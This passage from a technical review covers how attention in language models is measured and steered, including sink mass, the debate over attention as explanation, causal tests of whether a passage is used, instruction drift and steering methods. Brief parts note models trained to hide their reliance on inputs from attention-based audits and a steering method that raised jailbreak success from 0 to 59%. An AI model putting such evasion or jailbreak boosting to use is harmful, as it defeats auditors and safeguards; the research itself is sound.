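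Bertsch and colleagues got different results at two stages of the same task. They compared 26 models of about 7 billion parameters, some of which used QK norm, a step that rescales queries and keys before the dot product. At the end of prefill, the models with QK norm gave less attention to a fact hidden in a long document than the others did. During generation, there was little difference in how heads attended to the fact. Retrieval scores were very low in all the models, so the models may have been too weak for a clear test.

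Maiorca and colleagues used head profiles to decide how much of the KV cache each head should keep. They took one profile while Qwen3-8B read a document and another while it repeated the document in a second pass. Both profiles were stable across documents, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 between one document and the rest. But the cache budgets built from the reading queries were almost unrelated to those built from the repetition queries, with a correlation of about −0.1.

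With the cache cut to a quarter of its size, the model scored 94.8 on RULER using a budget from the second pass and 61.1 using one from the reading pass, compared with 95.4 with the full cache. Measurements over all positions of a prompt can therefore be stable and reproducible but miss what the model attends to when it answers. To study whether a model uses a document in its answer, one should record attention while it produces the answer.

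### Whether to remove the sink

Excluding a sink can reverse a conclusion about concentration. Head A in the earlier example has an effective number of 63 with its first token included. If that token is excluded and the other weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the number rises to 1,000. As with attention mass, a report should include both figures.

The definition of the sink also matters. Bertsch and colleagues count the first 100 visible tokens as the sink, but those tokens may belong to a system prompt. Oskin's broad definition has the same drawback.

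Neither sink mass nor entropy can serve as a general score for quality. *FocuSFT* treats the attention that sinks absorb as lost to relevant content. But among the models Bertsch and colleagues compared, those with more attention on the sink tended to have better long-context scores, and differences in sink attention accounted for 38% of the variation in scores. They also list high entropy as a positive indicator, whereas Hu and colleagues found that rising entropy accompanied failures in longer contexts. These entropy findings can both be right, because Bertsch and colleagues compared different models, while Hu and colleagues followed each model as its context grew.

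### How to compare context lengths

The maximum entropy, ln n, grows with the context, so many researchers divide the entropy by it. Vasylenko and colleagues use this normalised entropy, which approaches 1 as attention disperses. Another option is to divide the effective number of tokens by n. Both measures can change with n even when a head's behaviour doesn't, as the table shows for a head that always divides its attention evenly among 100 tokens.

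| Statistic | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of tokens | 100 | 100 |
| Effective number ÷ n | 10% | 0.01% |
| H ÷ ln n | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In real models, the conclusion can depend on how the statistic is normalised. In Llama-3.3-70B, the number of tokens carrying 95% of the attention grew more than fourfold between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens of context, but their share of the context fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. The same measurements could be described as attention spreading out or becoming more selective. In the full-attention model of Hu and colleagues, all three statistics rose between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. Mean entropy rose from 4.44 to 7.07, equivalent to about 85 and 1,176 effective tokens, or 1.0% and 1.8% of the context. Normalised entropy rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

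Dispersion may not show up in relative mass at all. If the context grows tenfold and a system prompt's mass falls from 5% to 0.5%, its relative mass stays the same. The mass itself is the right statistic for judging whether the prompt still receives enough attention.

Texts of different lengths also have to be comparable. Hu and colleagues took the last 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of the same 100 passages and measured attention from the final 16 tokens, so longer inputs differed only in having more earlier text. They took the absolute change in entropy for each head and query before averaging, so rises in some heads couldn't cancel falls in others. In the full-attention model, the average absolute change almost exactly matched the rise in mean entropy, so falls were rare or very small.

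## Testing whether a passage that receives attention is used

A passage can receive a large share of attention without affecting the model's output. Finding out whether the model used the passage requires changing it, or the model's access to it, and comparing the outputs. Researchers came to rely on such tests after a long debate over whether attention weights alone can explain a prediction.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

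*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied BiLSTMs with attention. These older networks read a text in both directions, then combine the vectors for all the words in a single attention step. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

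Attention weights did not reliably agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the change in the prediction from deleting each word. In one negative review, the model gave the word "waste" a high weight, but moving that weight to "was" left the prediction the same. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

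Attention weights in a BiLSTM correlate weakly with gradients partly because each word's vector already contains information about the surrounding words. When Jain and Wallace used a network that handles each word separately until the attention step, the correlation rose to about 0.65. Transformers mix tokens in every layer, so they have the same problem from the second layer on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights by hand, one text at a time, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that if a second set of weights gives the same prediction, the first explanation is not unique but may still be true. Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960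 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained new, adversarial models to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, so a model can reach the same predictions while attending to different words. But the original weights were more informative when used in a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation and combines the words using fixed weights. On film reviews, the classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones.

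*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes similarly mixed results from Serrano and Smith. They often had to remove many words before a classification changed, even though words with the most attention generally had more influence than those with the least.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, pointed out that most people who cite attention weights want to know which input words mattered most. They recommend answering that question with saliency methods, which follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight reflects a single step. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to give chosen words little attention while still relying on them. A developer could therefore keep a passage's attention weights below a set limit without reducing the passage's influence.

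Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. In long contexts, however, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output, because a head with 128 numbers per value vector reduces, for example, 100,000 weights to 128 outputs. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes this ambiguity by converting the weights to a form that the output determines uniquely. Replacing one set of converted weights with another changed the model's predictions. Finding a second set of raw weights that gives the same prediction is therefore weak evidence that attention doesn't matter.

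Studies of language models still find that the attention a passage receives can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed, and "Do not" received 0.6% either way. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of text inserted into a run. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that changed behaviour received less. That comparison uses only 36 matched cases, and it averages attention over the heads in one layer, which could hide differences in a few important heads.

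### The Jacobian as a measure of influence

The Jacobian is the set of derivatives of every output score with respect to every number in the input vectors. For an input token s and a later position t, the block Jₜₛ describes how the scores at t would respond to a tiny change in the vector at s. Maiorca and colleagues reduce it to one number per token:

influence of token s = Σₜ ‖Jₜₛ‖ ÷ (the same sum over all tokens)

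Here ‖Jₜₛ‖ is the square root of the sum of the block's squared entries. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one block has about 136 million entries, so they estimated ‖Jₜₛ‖ for a random subset of blocks. They multiplied each of these blocks by a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of the result equals, on average, the sum of the block's squared entries.

The rank correlation between this influence and marginal attention, given earlier, is 0.635 with value weighting and 0.534 without it. As a check, the researchers compared one document's attention with another document's influence, and the correlation fell to 0.022.

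Marginal attention and the Jacobian should agree to some extent. If the attention weights stay fixed, a single attention layer's contribution to Jₜₛ is a sum over heads, where each head's term is its attention weight times its value and output matrices. Applying one head's term to the vector at s gives a vector of length aₜₛ · ‖W vₛ‖, which is the head's value-weighted attention. Marginal attention adds these lengths, but the Jacobian adds the terms themselves, so heads that write in opposite directions can cancel. This cancellation appears to be small, since in four trained models the combined term was at most 17% smaller than it would be if the heads wrote at right angles to one another.

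Marginal attention also leaves out the feed-forward parts of the model, information relayed through several layers, and the token's effect on the attention weights. These omissions probably explain much of the disagreement. A rank correlation of 0.635 means marginal attention accounts for about 40% of the variation in the influence ranking, which is too little to judge a single passage.

One way to measure a passage's influence on an answer is to compute the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to all input vectors. Bastings and Filippova note that this takes only one forward and one backward pass. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input. If the passage has already made the model almost certain of an answer, the gradient can be near zero even though deleting the passage would change the answer. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging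 the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, but the result depends on which input is used as the blank.

### How a prompt's influence decays

Xiang used pairs of prompts with the same continuation to measure how long a prompt's influence lasts inside the model. The prompt offset is the difference between the two residual streams t tokens into the continuation. Xiang averaged this offset over eight continuations, which leaves the part that does not depend on the continuation, and fitted the size of the average to a power law, t^(−α).

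The main experiments used 100 pairs of prompts for each of four kinds of difference: a changed word, a paraphrase, a translation and an unrelated sentence. The models were small, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Beyond the first few layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55 to 0.7. In the last layer of Pythia-160m it was 0.66, so the offset at 1,000 tokens was about 22% of its size at 100. Before training, α in that layer was 0.36, which would leave 44%, so training made the prompt's effect fade faster. The size of the original difference had little effect on the rate, with an α of 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a single changed word.

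Xiang also measured how much of the offset came through the direct path and how much through relay. In the untrained model, attention to the prompt fell quickly, but relay maintained the offset. By the end of the measurement, relay accounted for 97% of the squared offset in the last layer.

In the trained model, the direct and relay contributions partly cancelled, which measuring only one path would have missed. In the last layer, the direct contribution decayed with an exponent of 0.41 and the relay contribution with an exponent of 0.23, but their sum decayed faster, with an exponent of 0.63.

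**The theoretical bound.** Xiang also proves an upper limit on the offset. By the same argument as the dispersion lemma, a prompt of P tokens can receive at most P · exp(δ)/(P + t) of a head's attention, where δ is the logit spread. The direct path therefore shrinks in proportion to P/t. In the second layer, tokens can also read the offsets of the continuation tokens before them. The average of P/1, P/2, …, P/t is about P · ln t/t, so relay adds a factor of ln t. Each further layer can add another, which for a model with L layers gives:

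offset after t tokens ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The constant C depends on the model's weights and can grow exponentially with depth. The limit on attention is also uninformative unless t is much larger than P · exp(δ). In the first three layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the median logit spread was 17 to 18. With a prompt of 26 tokens, P · exp(17) is about 600 million tokens, but the measurements stopped at 1,024. The bound shows that the offset must eventually vanish, but it gives no usable estimate for a real context.

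This result also applies only when the text after the prompt is fixed. When the models wrote their own continuations, the prompt influenced the text they wrote, which then influenced what followed. After 512 tokens, a classifier could still identify the prompt's language from a short stretch of output 81 to 84% of the time, but it could no longer identify details or paraphrases. These figures come from only three sets of prompts.

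Raw attention to the prompt predicted the decay, α, only during a short phase early in training. Before that phase, attention weights did not capture the large contribution from relay. Afterward, attention sinks in the prompt received most of the attention to the prompt but carried little of its content.

If the offset decays because a growing context dilutes attention to the prompt, restoring that attention should slow the decay. Xiang tested this by adding s · log((q + 1)/P) to the attention logits from a continuation token at position q to every prompt token except the first. At full strength, s = 1, this exactly cancels the dilution in a head that spreads its attention evenly. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation.

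The table shows α in the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m and the change in perplexity on ordinary text.

| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

The placebo makes it unlikely that the boost changed α simply by damaging the model. At s = 0.75, the prompt boost did less damage than the full-strength placebo but slowed the decay much more. The placebo also had some effect, probably because its boosted tokens come right after the prompt and have absorbed information from it. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting measured in these networks. However, the causal test covers only one small model, and it measures a difference in the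 residual stream, which may not change an answer.

### Values the model holds but does not report

A model can also carry the right information to its last layer and still give a wrong answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls this a procedural hallucination. In the paper's simplest task, the model reads a context that assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and must then give the first key's value. There are about 50 possible values, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

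With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of trials. For the trials in which it named a wrong value, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right value from the final layer's residual stream. The probe succeeded in 74% of them. With 512 tokens of filler, the model was never right, but the probe still recovered the right value in 39% of the trials in which the model named a wrong one. Because only attention moves information between positions, some heads must have moved the value to the position where the model answered.

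The researchers also copied internal activations from successful runs into failing ones. Late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while late feed-forward layers tended to corrupt it. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off one attention head helped the correct value against its competitor, and switching off another hurt it.

Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. Karim and colleagues describe controls that repeat an uninformative or wrong assignment but don't report the results, so part of the gain may come from the repeated format rather than the value. The filler was also unusually hard because it repeated a competing value 12 times. The researchers don't claim that the same mechanism explains all failures on ordinary documents.

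A probe shows only that the information is present in a form a classifier can learn to read. An auditor who uses a probe to find a malicious instruction in the residual stream still has to test whether the instruction changes the output.

### Finding out why a head attends

Attention-causal communication works backward to find what made a head attend to a token. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced the approach, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved it.

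Leaving aside position encoding and scaling, an attention logit has the form xᵢᵀ Ω xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions:

xᵢᵀ Ω xⱼ = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term is large when xᵢ points along uₖ and xⱼ along vₖ. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit splits further into the contribution of each earlier part of the model along each direction. The improved method ranks these contributions with integrated gradients, then removes them in order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It recomputes the softmax after each removal, because a contribution affects the attention weight only if it raises one token's logit relative to the others.

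Applying this method repeatedly, starting from the parts of the model that directly affect the answer, traces a circuit for a single prompt from one forward pass. Franco and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". In Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 215 connections, compared with 7,086 under the original method. Removing some of the signals often changed task performance measurably but barely changed the residual stream.

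The method could show an auditor which features of a web page draw a head's attention. But it stops removing signals once the attention weight falls, whether or not the answer has changed, so it can't replace a test of the output. The evaluations used short prompts and models of at most about 2 billion parameters.

### Removing, replacing, masking and moving a passage

The experimenter must first choose an outcome to measure, such as the probability of a particular answer or how often the model follows an instruction. Each test below changes one thing about the passage and makes the same kind of change to a control.

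| Test | Change | What a different output indicates | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete the passage | The passage's presence matters | Delete unrelated text of the same length |
| Replace | Substitute a different fact or neutral text of the same length | The passage's content matters | Reword the passage and keep its facts |
| Mask | Set attention weights on the passage to zero for chosen later tokens | Those tokens' direct access matters | Mask unrelated text with similar attention mass |
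| Move | Put the passage elsewhere in the context | The passage's position matters | Move unrelated text in the same way |

Deleting the passage is the easiest test to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret because deletion also shortens the context, shifts the later tokens and slightly raises the attention available to everything else. The test can also miss a real influence. If two web pages give the same price, deleting either one may change nothing, so the test should also delete both together. If the model learned the answer in training, deleting the source won't change it, so tests should use invented facts.

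**Replacement** keeps the passage's length and position the same. The most convincing version changes a fact and checks whether the answer changes to match. If changing a page's price from 40 to 55 euros changes the answer to 55, the model almost certainly used the page. A drop in the probability of "40" would be weaker evidence by itself, because a strange input can disturb a model for other reasons. Bastings and Filippova give the same warning about any test that erases part of the input.

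Replacement text that is meant to be neutral can still give the model a cue. For example, Karim and colleagues replace evidence with the marker "[REDACTED]", which signals that something is missing. They therefore also describe deleting the evidence and masking it with something of the same length, and they accept a result only if it holds for every version.

**Masking** requires access to the model, but it can separate a passage's direct influence on the answer from influence relayed through other tokens. Suppose a page comes before the user's question and the model gives the right price a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.80 when the page is masked only for the answer's tokens, and to 0.10 when it is also masked for the question's tokens. Most of the page's influence then passes through the question. The second masked run must repeat prefill with the mask in place, because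 the ordinary KV cache already contains information that the question's tokens took from the page.

Masking a passage also redistributes the attention it would have received. If the passage contains an attention sink, the model may fail because it lost the sink, not because it needed the content. Experimenters should therefore leave the sink visible, or mask a control passage that also contains one. Masking a single head is a poor test of whether the passage matters, because other heads can compensate.

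Moving a passage can show why a model doesn't use it. If the model follows an instruction placed next to the question but not the same instruction placed 100,000 tokens earlier, the problem is the instruction's position rather than the model's ability to follow it. Repeating the instruction near the question also tests this, but leaves two copies in the context.

The scoring method can hide an effect in any of these tests. If a test keeps the original answer fixed and adds up the probabilities of all its tokens, the early tokens may already reveal the fact, in which case the later ones will stay likely without the passage. Scoring the first token that depends on the passage is better. If the model instead writes a new answer each time, a small early difference can change everything after it, so comparing many runs is more reliable.

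### Testing hosted models

Users of hosted models can remove, replace and move text in their own part of the context, but they can't mask attention. If the service returns token probabilities, one run of each version may reveal a small effect on a prompt. If it returns only text, users have to count answers over repeated runs. With 100 runs of each version, the difference between the two versions' answer rates has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so an effect that appears in 1% of runs will probably go unnoticed. The host may also shorten or summarise a long context before the model reads it, so these tests measure the whole service and not just the model.

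Karim and colleagues use token probabilities to audit the evidence that a model cites. For each claim, a second model estimates how likely it is that the text supports the claim, first with the cited passages and then with those passages blanked out. The audit flags claims whose probability rises too little when the passages are present. In synthetic tests with Mistral-7B at a distance of 2,048 tokens, 99.5% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 63.7% of flagged answers. Because the audit tests only whether the cited text supports the claim, an answer can pass even if the first model didn't rely on that text.

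Long-context benchmarks apply the same ideas on a larger scale. In many of their tasks, the model has to report an arbitrary value placed in a long text. Because the value is arbitrary, the model can only get it from the context. Varying the value and its position turns such a task into a replacement and movement test. In October 2026, Maiorca and colleagues published scores on all 13 tasks of RULER for five open models with their full KV caches.

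| Model | RULER score at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 92.2 |
| phi-4 | 91.0 |

At 4,096 tokens, these models can evidently find and use most of what the tasks require. But that is only about 2% of a 200,000-token context, and BlockSearch's collapse on larger collections shows that short tests can be a poor guide to performance on longer inputs. None of the five is a current hosted frontier model, so a deployer who relies on such a model has to test it at the length they plan to use.

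Such a test should spread invented facts over the beginning, middle and end of a realistic context and include similar but wrong facts as decoys. The questions should describe each fact without repeating its words, since Oskin's tests showed how much shared words can inflate scores at long distances. A good score shows that the model can use a passage at those positions. Finding out whether it used a particular passage for a particular answer still requires changing that passage and asking again.

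## Raising attention to chosen text during inference

A model may follow an instruction, usually one in the system prompt, early in a conversation but stop following it as the conversation gets longer. The deployer can then reword or repeat the instruction, or change the attention computation to give it more weight.

### Instruction drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. Each round, they put a test question to one copy and scored the answer with a short program, such as a language detector for the instruction to reply in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted markedly from its system prompt within eight rounds and began to follow the other copy's instructions.

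The researchers then tracked the attention mass on the system prompt in one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The mass stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer and dropped sharply at each new turn. If dilution by a longer context were the only cause, the mass would fall with every token, so text from the other speaker seems to matter more than the length of the context. The researchers treat the link between falling attention and drift as a hypothesis.

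Newer models drift too, as Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of two open models played a student with ADHD. Four model judges rated how strongly the student showed the symptoms, and no intervention stopped the drift. The study did not measure attention, and low attention may not be the cause, since HIPO's training improved compliance while barely changing attention mass.

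### What wording can achieve

In experiments by Leins and colleagues, repeating the full persona during the conversation reduced drift by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27%. The most effective intervention, which reduced drift by 87%, was an instruction that another model wrote to fit that point in the conversation. It compared the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and said what to correct. However, that model saw ratings from the questionnaire that the study used to measure drift, so behaviour the questionnaire doesn't cover may have improved less. Intervening only when drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

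Repetition also helps with simpler instructions. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) found that accuracy fell by about 20% over five-turn conversations when the instructions appeared only at the start, and by about 5% when every turn repeated them.

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, found that putting the relevant words of a text in capitals raised attention to them in all seven non-reasoning language models they tested, but the extra attention did not reliably make answers more accurate.

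There is also a mathematical limit on what a prompt can do to one attention layer. The Self-Attention Control Theorem, from Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, considers a fixed text and a prompt of k tokens that someone may choose freely. It says that no such prompt can produce a desired output at every token of the text if, for any token i,

‖yᵢ⊥‖ > k · exp(α) · σᵥ · Mᵤ / gᵢ

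Here yᵢ is the layer's output at token i without the prompt, and yᵢ⊥ is its component perpendicular to the desired output. Mᵤ is the maximum length of a prompt token's vector, σᵥ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector, and α is an upper limit on the logit between a text token and a prompt token. The term gᵢ is the sum of exp(logit) over the tokens of the fixed text.

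The proof comes down to three steps:

1. Before softmax divides by its total, the text contributes gᵢ · yᵢ to the output at token i, and each prompt token contributes its value vector times exp(logit).
2. The desired output has no perpendicular part, so the prompt's contributions must cancel gᵢ · yᵢ⊥ exactly.
3. One prompt token contributes at most exp(α) · σᵥ · Mᵤ, so k tokens contribute at most k times as much. If that is less than gᵢ · ‖yᵢ⊥‖, they can't cancel it.

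The limit rises in proportion to the prompt's length and falls as the text grows, because gᵢ then has more terms. The limit therefore allows a fixed system prompt less influence on the layer in a longer context.

In practice the theorem rules out very little, because exp(α) is large. If prompt and text vectors have the same maximum length, the condition can hold only when gᵢ is greater than k · exp(α). With an α of 20 and text tokens that contribute 1 each to gᵢ, the condition can't hold for even a one-token prompt until the text exceeds 485 million tokens. The theorem also covers only a single layer with no residual stream or feed-forward part. An output that it doesn't rule out may still be unreachable.

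Experiments on whole models suggest that short prompts can strongly influence the next token. Bhargava and colleagues used search algorithms to find prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model produce a chosen token after 8 to 32 tokens of Wikipedia text. They succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the original text. When they drew targets evenly from the model's full ranking of tokens by likelihood, the success rate for Falcon-7B was 46%. These prompts control only one token and are not ones a person would write, so the results provide little evidence about the influence of a readable system prompt 100,000 tokens back.

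### What a logit bias does

Suppose the exponentials of a span's logits add up to S and those of all other tokens add up to R. The span's attention mass is a = S/(S + R), so its odds, a/(1 − a), equal S/R. Adding b to each of the span's logits multiplies S by exp(b) and leaves R alone. The odds are therefore multiplied by exp(b), and the bias needed to move the mass from a to a′ is

b = ln[ a′(1 − a) / (a(1 − a′)) ]

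To raise a system prompt's attention mass from 2% to 20%, the odds must go from 1/49 to 1/4. That is a factor of 12.25, so b = ln(12.25), or about 2.5. The weights within the span keep their proportions to one another, as do the weights outside it.

The same bias has very different effects on different heads:

| Mass before | b = 1 | b = 2.5 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 23% |
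| 2% | 5.3% | 20% | 75% |
| 20% | 40% | 75% | 97% |

A bias of 2.5 that gives the prompt a useful share of attention in one head can leave almost no attention for the user's question in another. The right bias also depends on context length. If similar text makes the context ten times longer, the prompt's odds of receiving attention fall tenfold, and the bias b must rise by ln 10, about 2.3, to compensate. For this reason, the bias that Xiang tested against a placebo grew with distance.

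If the biased span includes an attention sink, most of the added attention goes to the sink. The head described earlier gives 80% of its attention to the first token, 5% to the system prompt and 15% to everything else. A bias of 2.5 on the prompt alone raises the prompt's share to 39%. If the span also includes the first token, the prompt's share rises to only 5.8%, and the share for the rest of the context falls from 15% to 1.4%.

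### Methods that set the mass directly

**Split-softmax**, from Li, Liu and colleagues, raises the system prompt's attention mass in every head from a to a^k, where k is between 0 and 1, then rescales all the weights so that they still sum to 1. A mass of 2% becomes 14% with k = 0.5, and 20% with k at about 0.41.

One experiment compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods reduced MMLU scores as they got stronger. For a similar drop in score, split-softmax generally kept the model at least as close to its instructions as the other two did. It did better than repetition early in a conversation and worse later on. The experiment used only five system prompts.

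**SpotLight** (Venkateswaran and Contractor) acts only when a span's attention mass a is below a target t. It then adds ln(t/a) to the span's logits in every head and layer. Reaching the target exactly would require the ratio of odds, which is slightly larger than this ratio of masses, so SpotLight usually falls short. For a move from 2% to 20%, it adds ln 10, or 2.3, and the mass reaches 16.9%. In general, the new mass is t/(1 + t − a), which the paper proves lies between t/(1 + t) and t. Some later descriptions wrongly call the target a guaranteed minimum.

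In seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, SpotLight with a target of 0.1 added 5 to 11 percentage points to the share of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction. IFEval uses a program to check simple requirements such as a minimum word count. Steering a single layer often made Llama 3.1 8B perform worse than no steering, which is the main argument for steering all layers.

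These gains are measured from a low baseline. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42% without steering here, but 73.5% in Kang and Kim's (2026) *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. Both teams used a model to rewrite the prompts so that instructions were separate from tasks, but they used different models. SpotLight may partly be making up for a weaker set-up.

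### Methods that apply a fixed boost

**PASTA** is the oldest of the general steering methods. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention weights outside the chosen span by a small number, usually 0.01, and rescales each row to sum to 1. This is the same as adding ln 100, or about 4.6, to the span's logits. A span that had 2% of a head's attention would then have 67%, which helps explain why PASTA steers only some heads. To choose the heads, the user steers one at a time on a set of examples and keeps those that improve the results. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), which introduced PASTA, reports that it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on four tasks by an average of 22% over prompting with examples.

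**InstABoost** adds one constant b to the instruction's logits in all heads and layers. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues chose this method in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) after analysing a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the context supply competing rules. If m instruction rules and c context rules apply at some step, the instruction's share of the update is m · exp(b) / (m · exp(b) + c). A contrary rule must then be stronger by a factor of (m · exp(b) + c)/(m + c) to override the instruction. The formula also predicts that a large b does damage, because the user's question is part of the context and its share shrinks towards zero.

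The researchers tested the methods on Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the model did what the instruction asked.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Question answering | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 86% | 69% | 0% | 62.5% | 64% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82% | 0% | 56% | 58% |
| SpotLight | 79% | 93% | 2.5% | 58% | 58% |
| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88% | 59% | 62.5% | 62% |

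InstABoost was the most consistent, but the researchers tuned its strength and SpotLight's while leaving PASTA at its usual 0.01. In the jailbreak column, success means getting the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and boosting the instruction raised the success rate from 0 to 59%. A deployed system that boosted text an attacker can write to would strengthen the attack.

### Methods that edit the keys

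**SEKA** changes the keys of the chosen tokens before the head computes any logits. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, first recorded the keys of the same passages followed by a relevant question and by an irrelevant one. A singular value decomposition of these recordings gives the directions most and least associated with relevance. During inference, SEKA enlarges the key's components along these directions:

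k′ = k + (g⁺P⁺k + g⁻P⁻k)/2

P⁺ and P⁻ project the key onto the two sets of directions, and g⁺ and g⁻ set the strengths. SEKA edits only the key-value heads whose keys differed enough between relevant and irrelevant questions. A variant, AdaSEKA, learns projections for four kinds of task and mixes them according to the query at the end of the prompt.

SEKA changes a token's logit by an amount that depends on both the query and the key, and the change can be negative. There is no simple formula for the resulting attention mass, so a user who needs a particular share has to measure it. Li, Niu and colleagues report that SEKA outperforms earlier methods on tasks such as extracting a person's occupation from a long biography.

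**Directer**, the method of Kang and Kim, multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100. This multiplies their logits by 100 too, so a logit of 0.1 becomes 10 and a logit of −0.1 becomes −10. Within the instruction, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest logit, and in a head where all the instruction's logits are negative, the instruction loses its attention altogether. Such a drastic change would ruin most text, so Directer checks every token it produces:

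1. The model computes its ordinary next-token probabilities. If the second most likely token is less than half as probable as the first, Directer skips steering for this token.
2. Otherwise, it runs the model again with the instruction's keys scaled in all layers.
3. It accepts the steered result if the new top token had at least half the probability of the original top token in the ordinary run.
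4. If not, it halves the number of steered layers, keeping those where steering has the most effect on the model's attention outputs, and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses the ordinary result.

If three tokens have ordinary probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, steering can switch the model to the second token but not the third. This restriction explains how Directer can steer so strongly and still be safe, but it also prevents Directer from correcting the model when, for example, a malicious web page has made the wrong token almost certain.

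On Llama 3.1 8B, Kang and Kim compared the methods on IFEval and on school mathematics problems with a required answer format.

| Method | IFEval, all instructions followed | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Asterisks around instructions | 75.3% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, 0.01 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
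| PASTA, 0.1 | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Directer | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

Directer did best overall, but on the mathematics problems, putting a few worked examples in the prompt did equally well and required no access to the model's internals. Directer raised the average of two IFEval accuracy scores from 77.5% to 81.8%, but scaling the keys of random prompt tokens still gave 79.2%, so some of the gain may have little to do with the instruction.

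### Running the methods with fused kernels

A fused kernel never stores the attention weights, so a method that edits them after softmax can't use one directly.

| Method | Heads or layers | Preparation | Standard fused kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax | All | None | Not as published |
| SpotLight | All | None | Not as published |
| PASTA | Selected heads | Test heads on examples | Not as published |
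| InstABoost | All | Choose b | If the kernel accepts a bias |
| SEKA | Selected key-value heads | Learn projections, choose heads | Yes |
| Directer | Layers chosen for each token | Rank the layers once per prompt | Yes |

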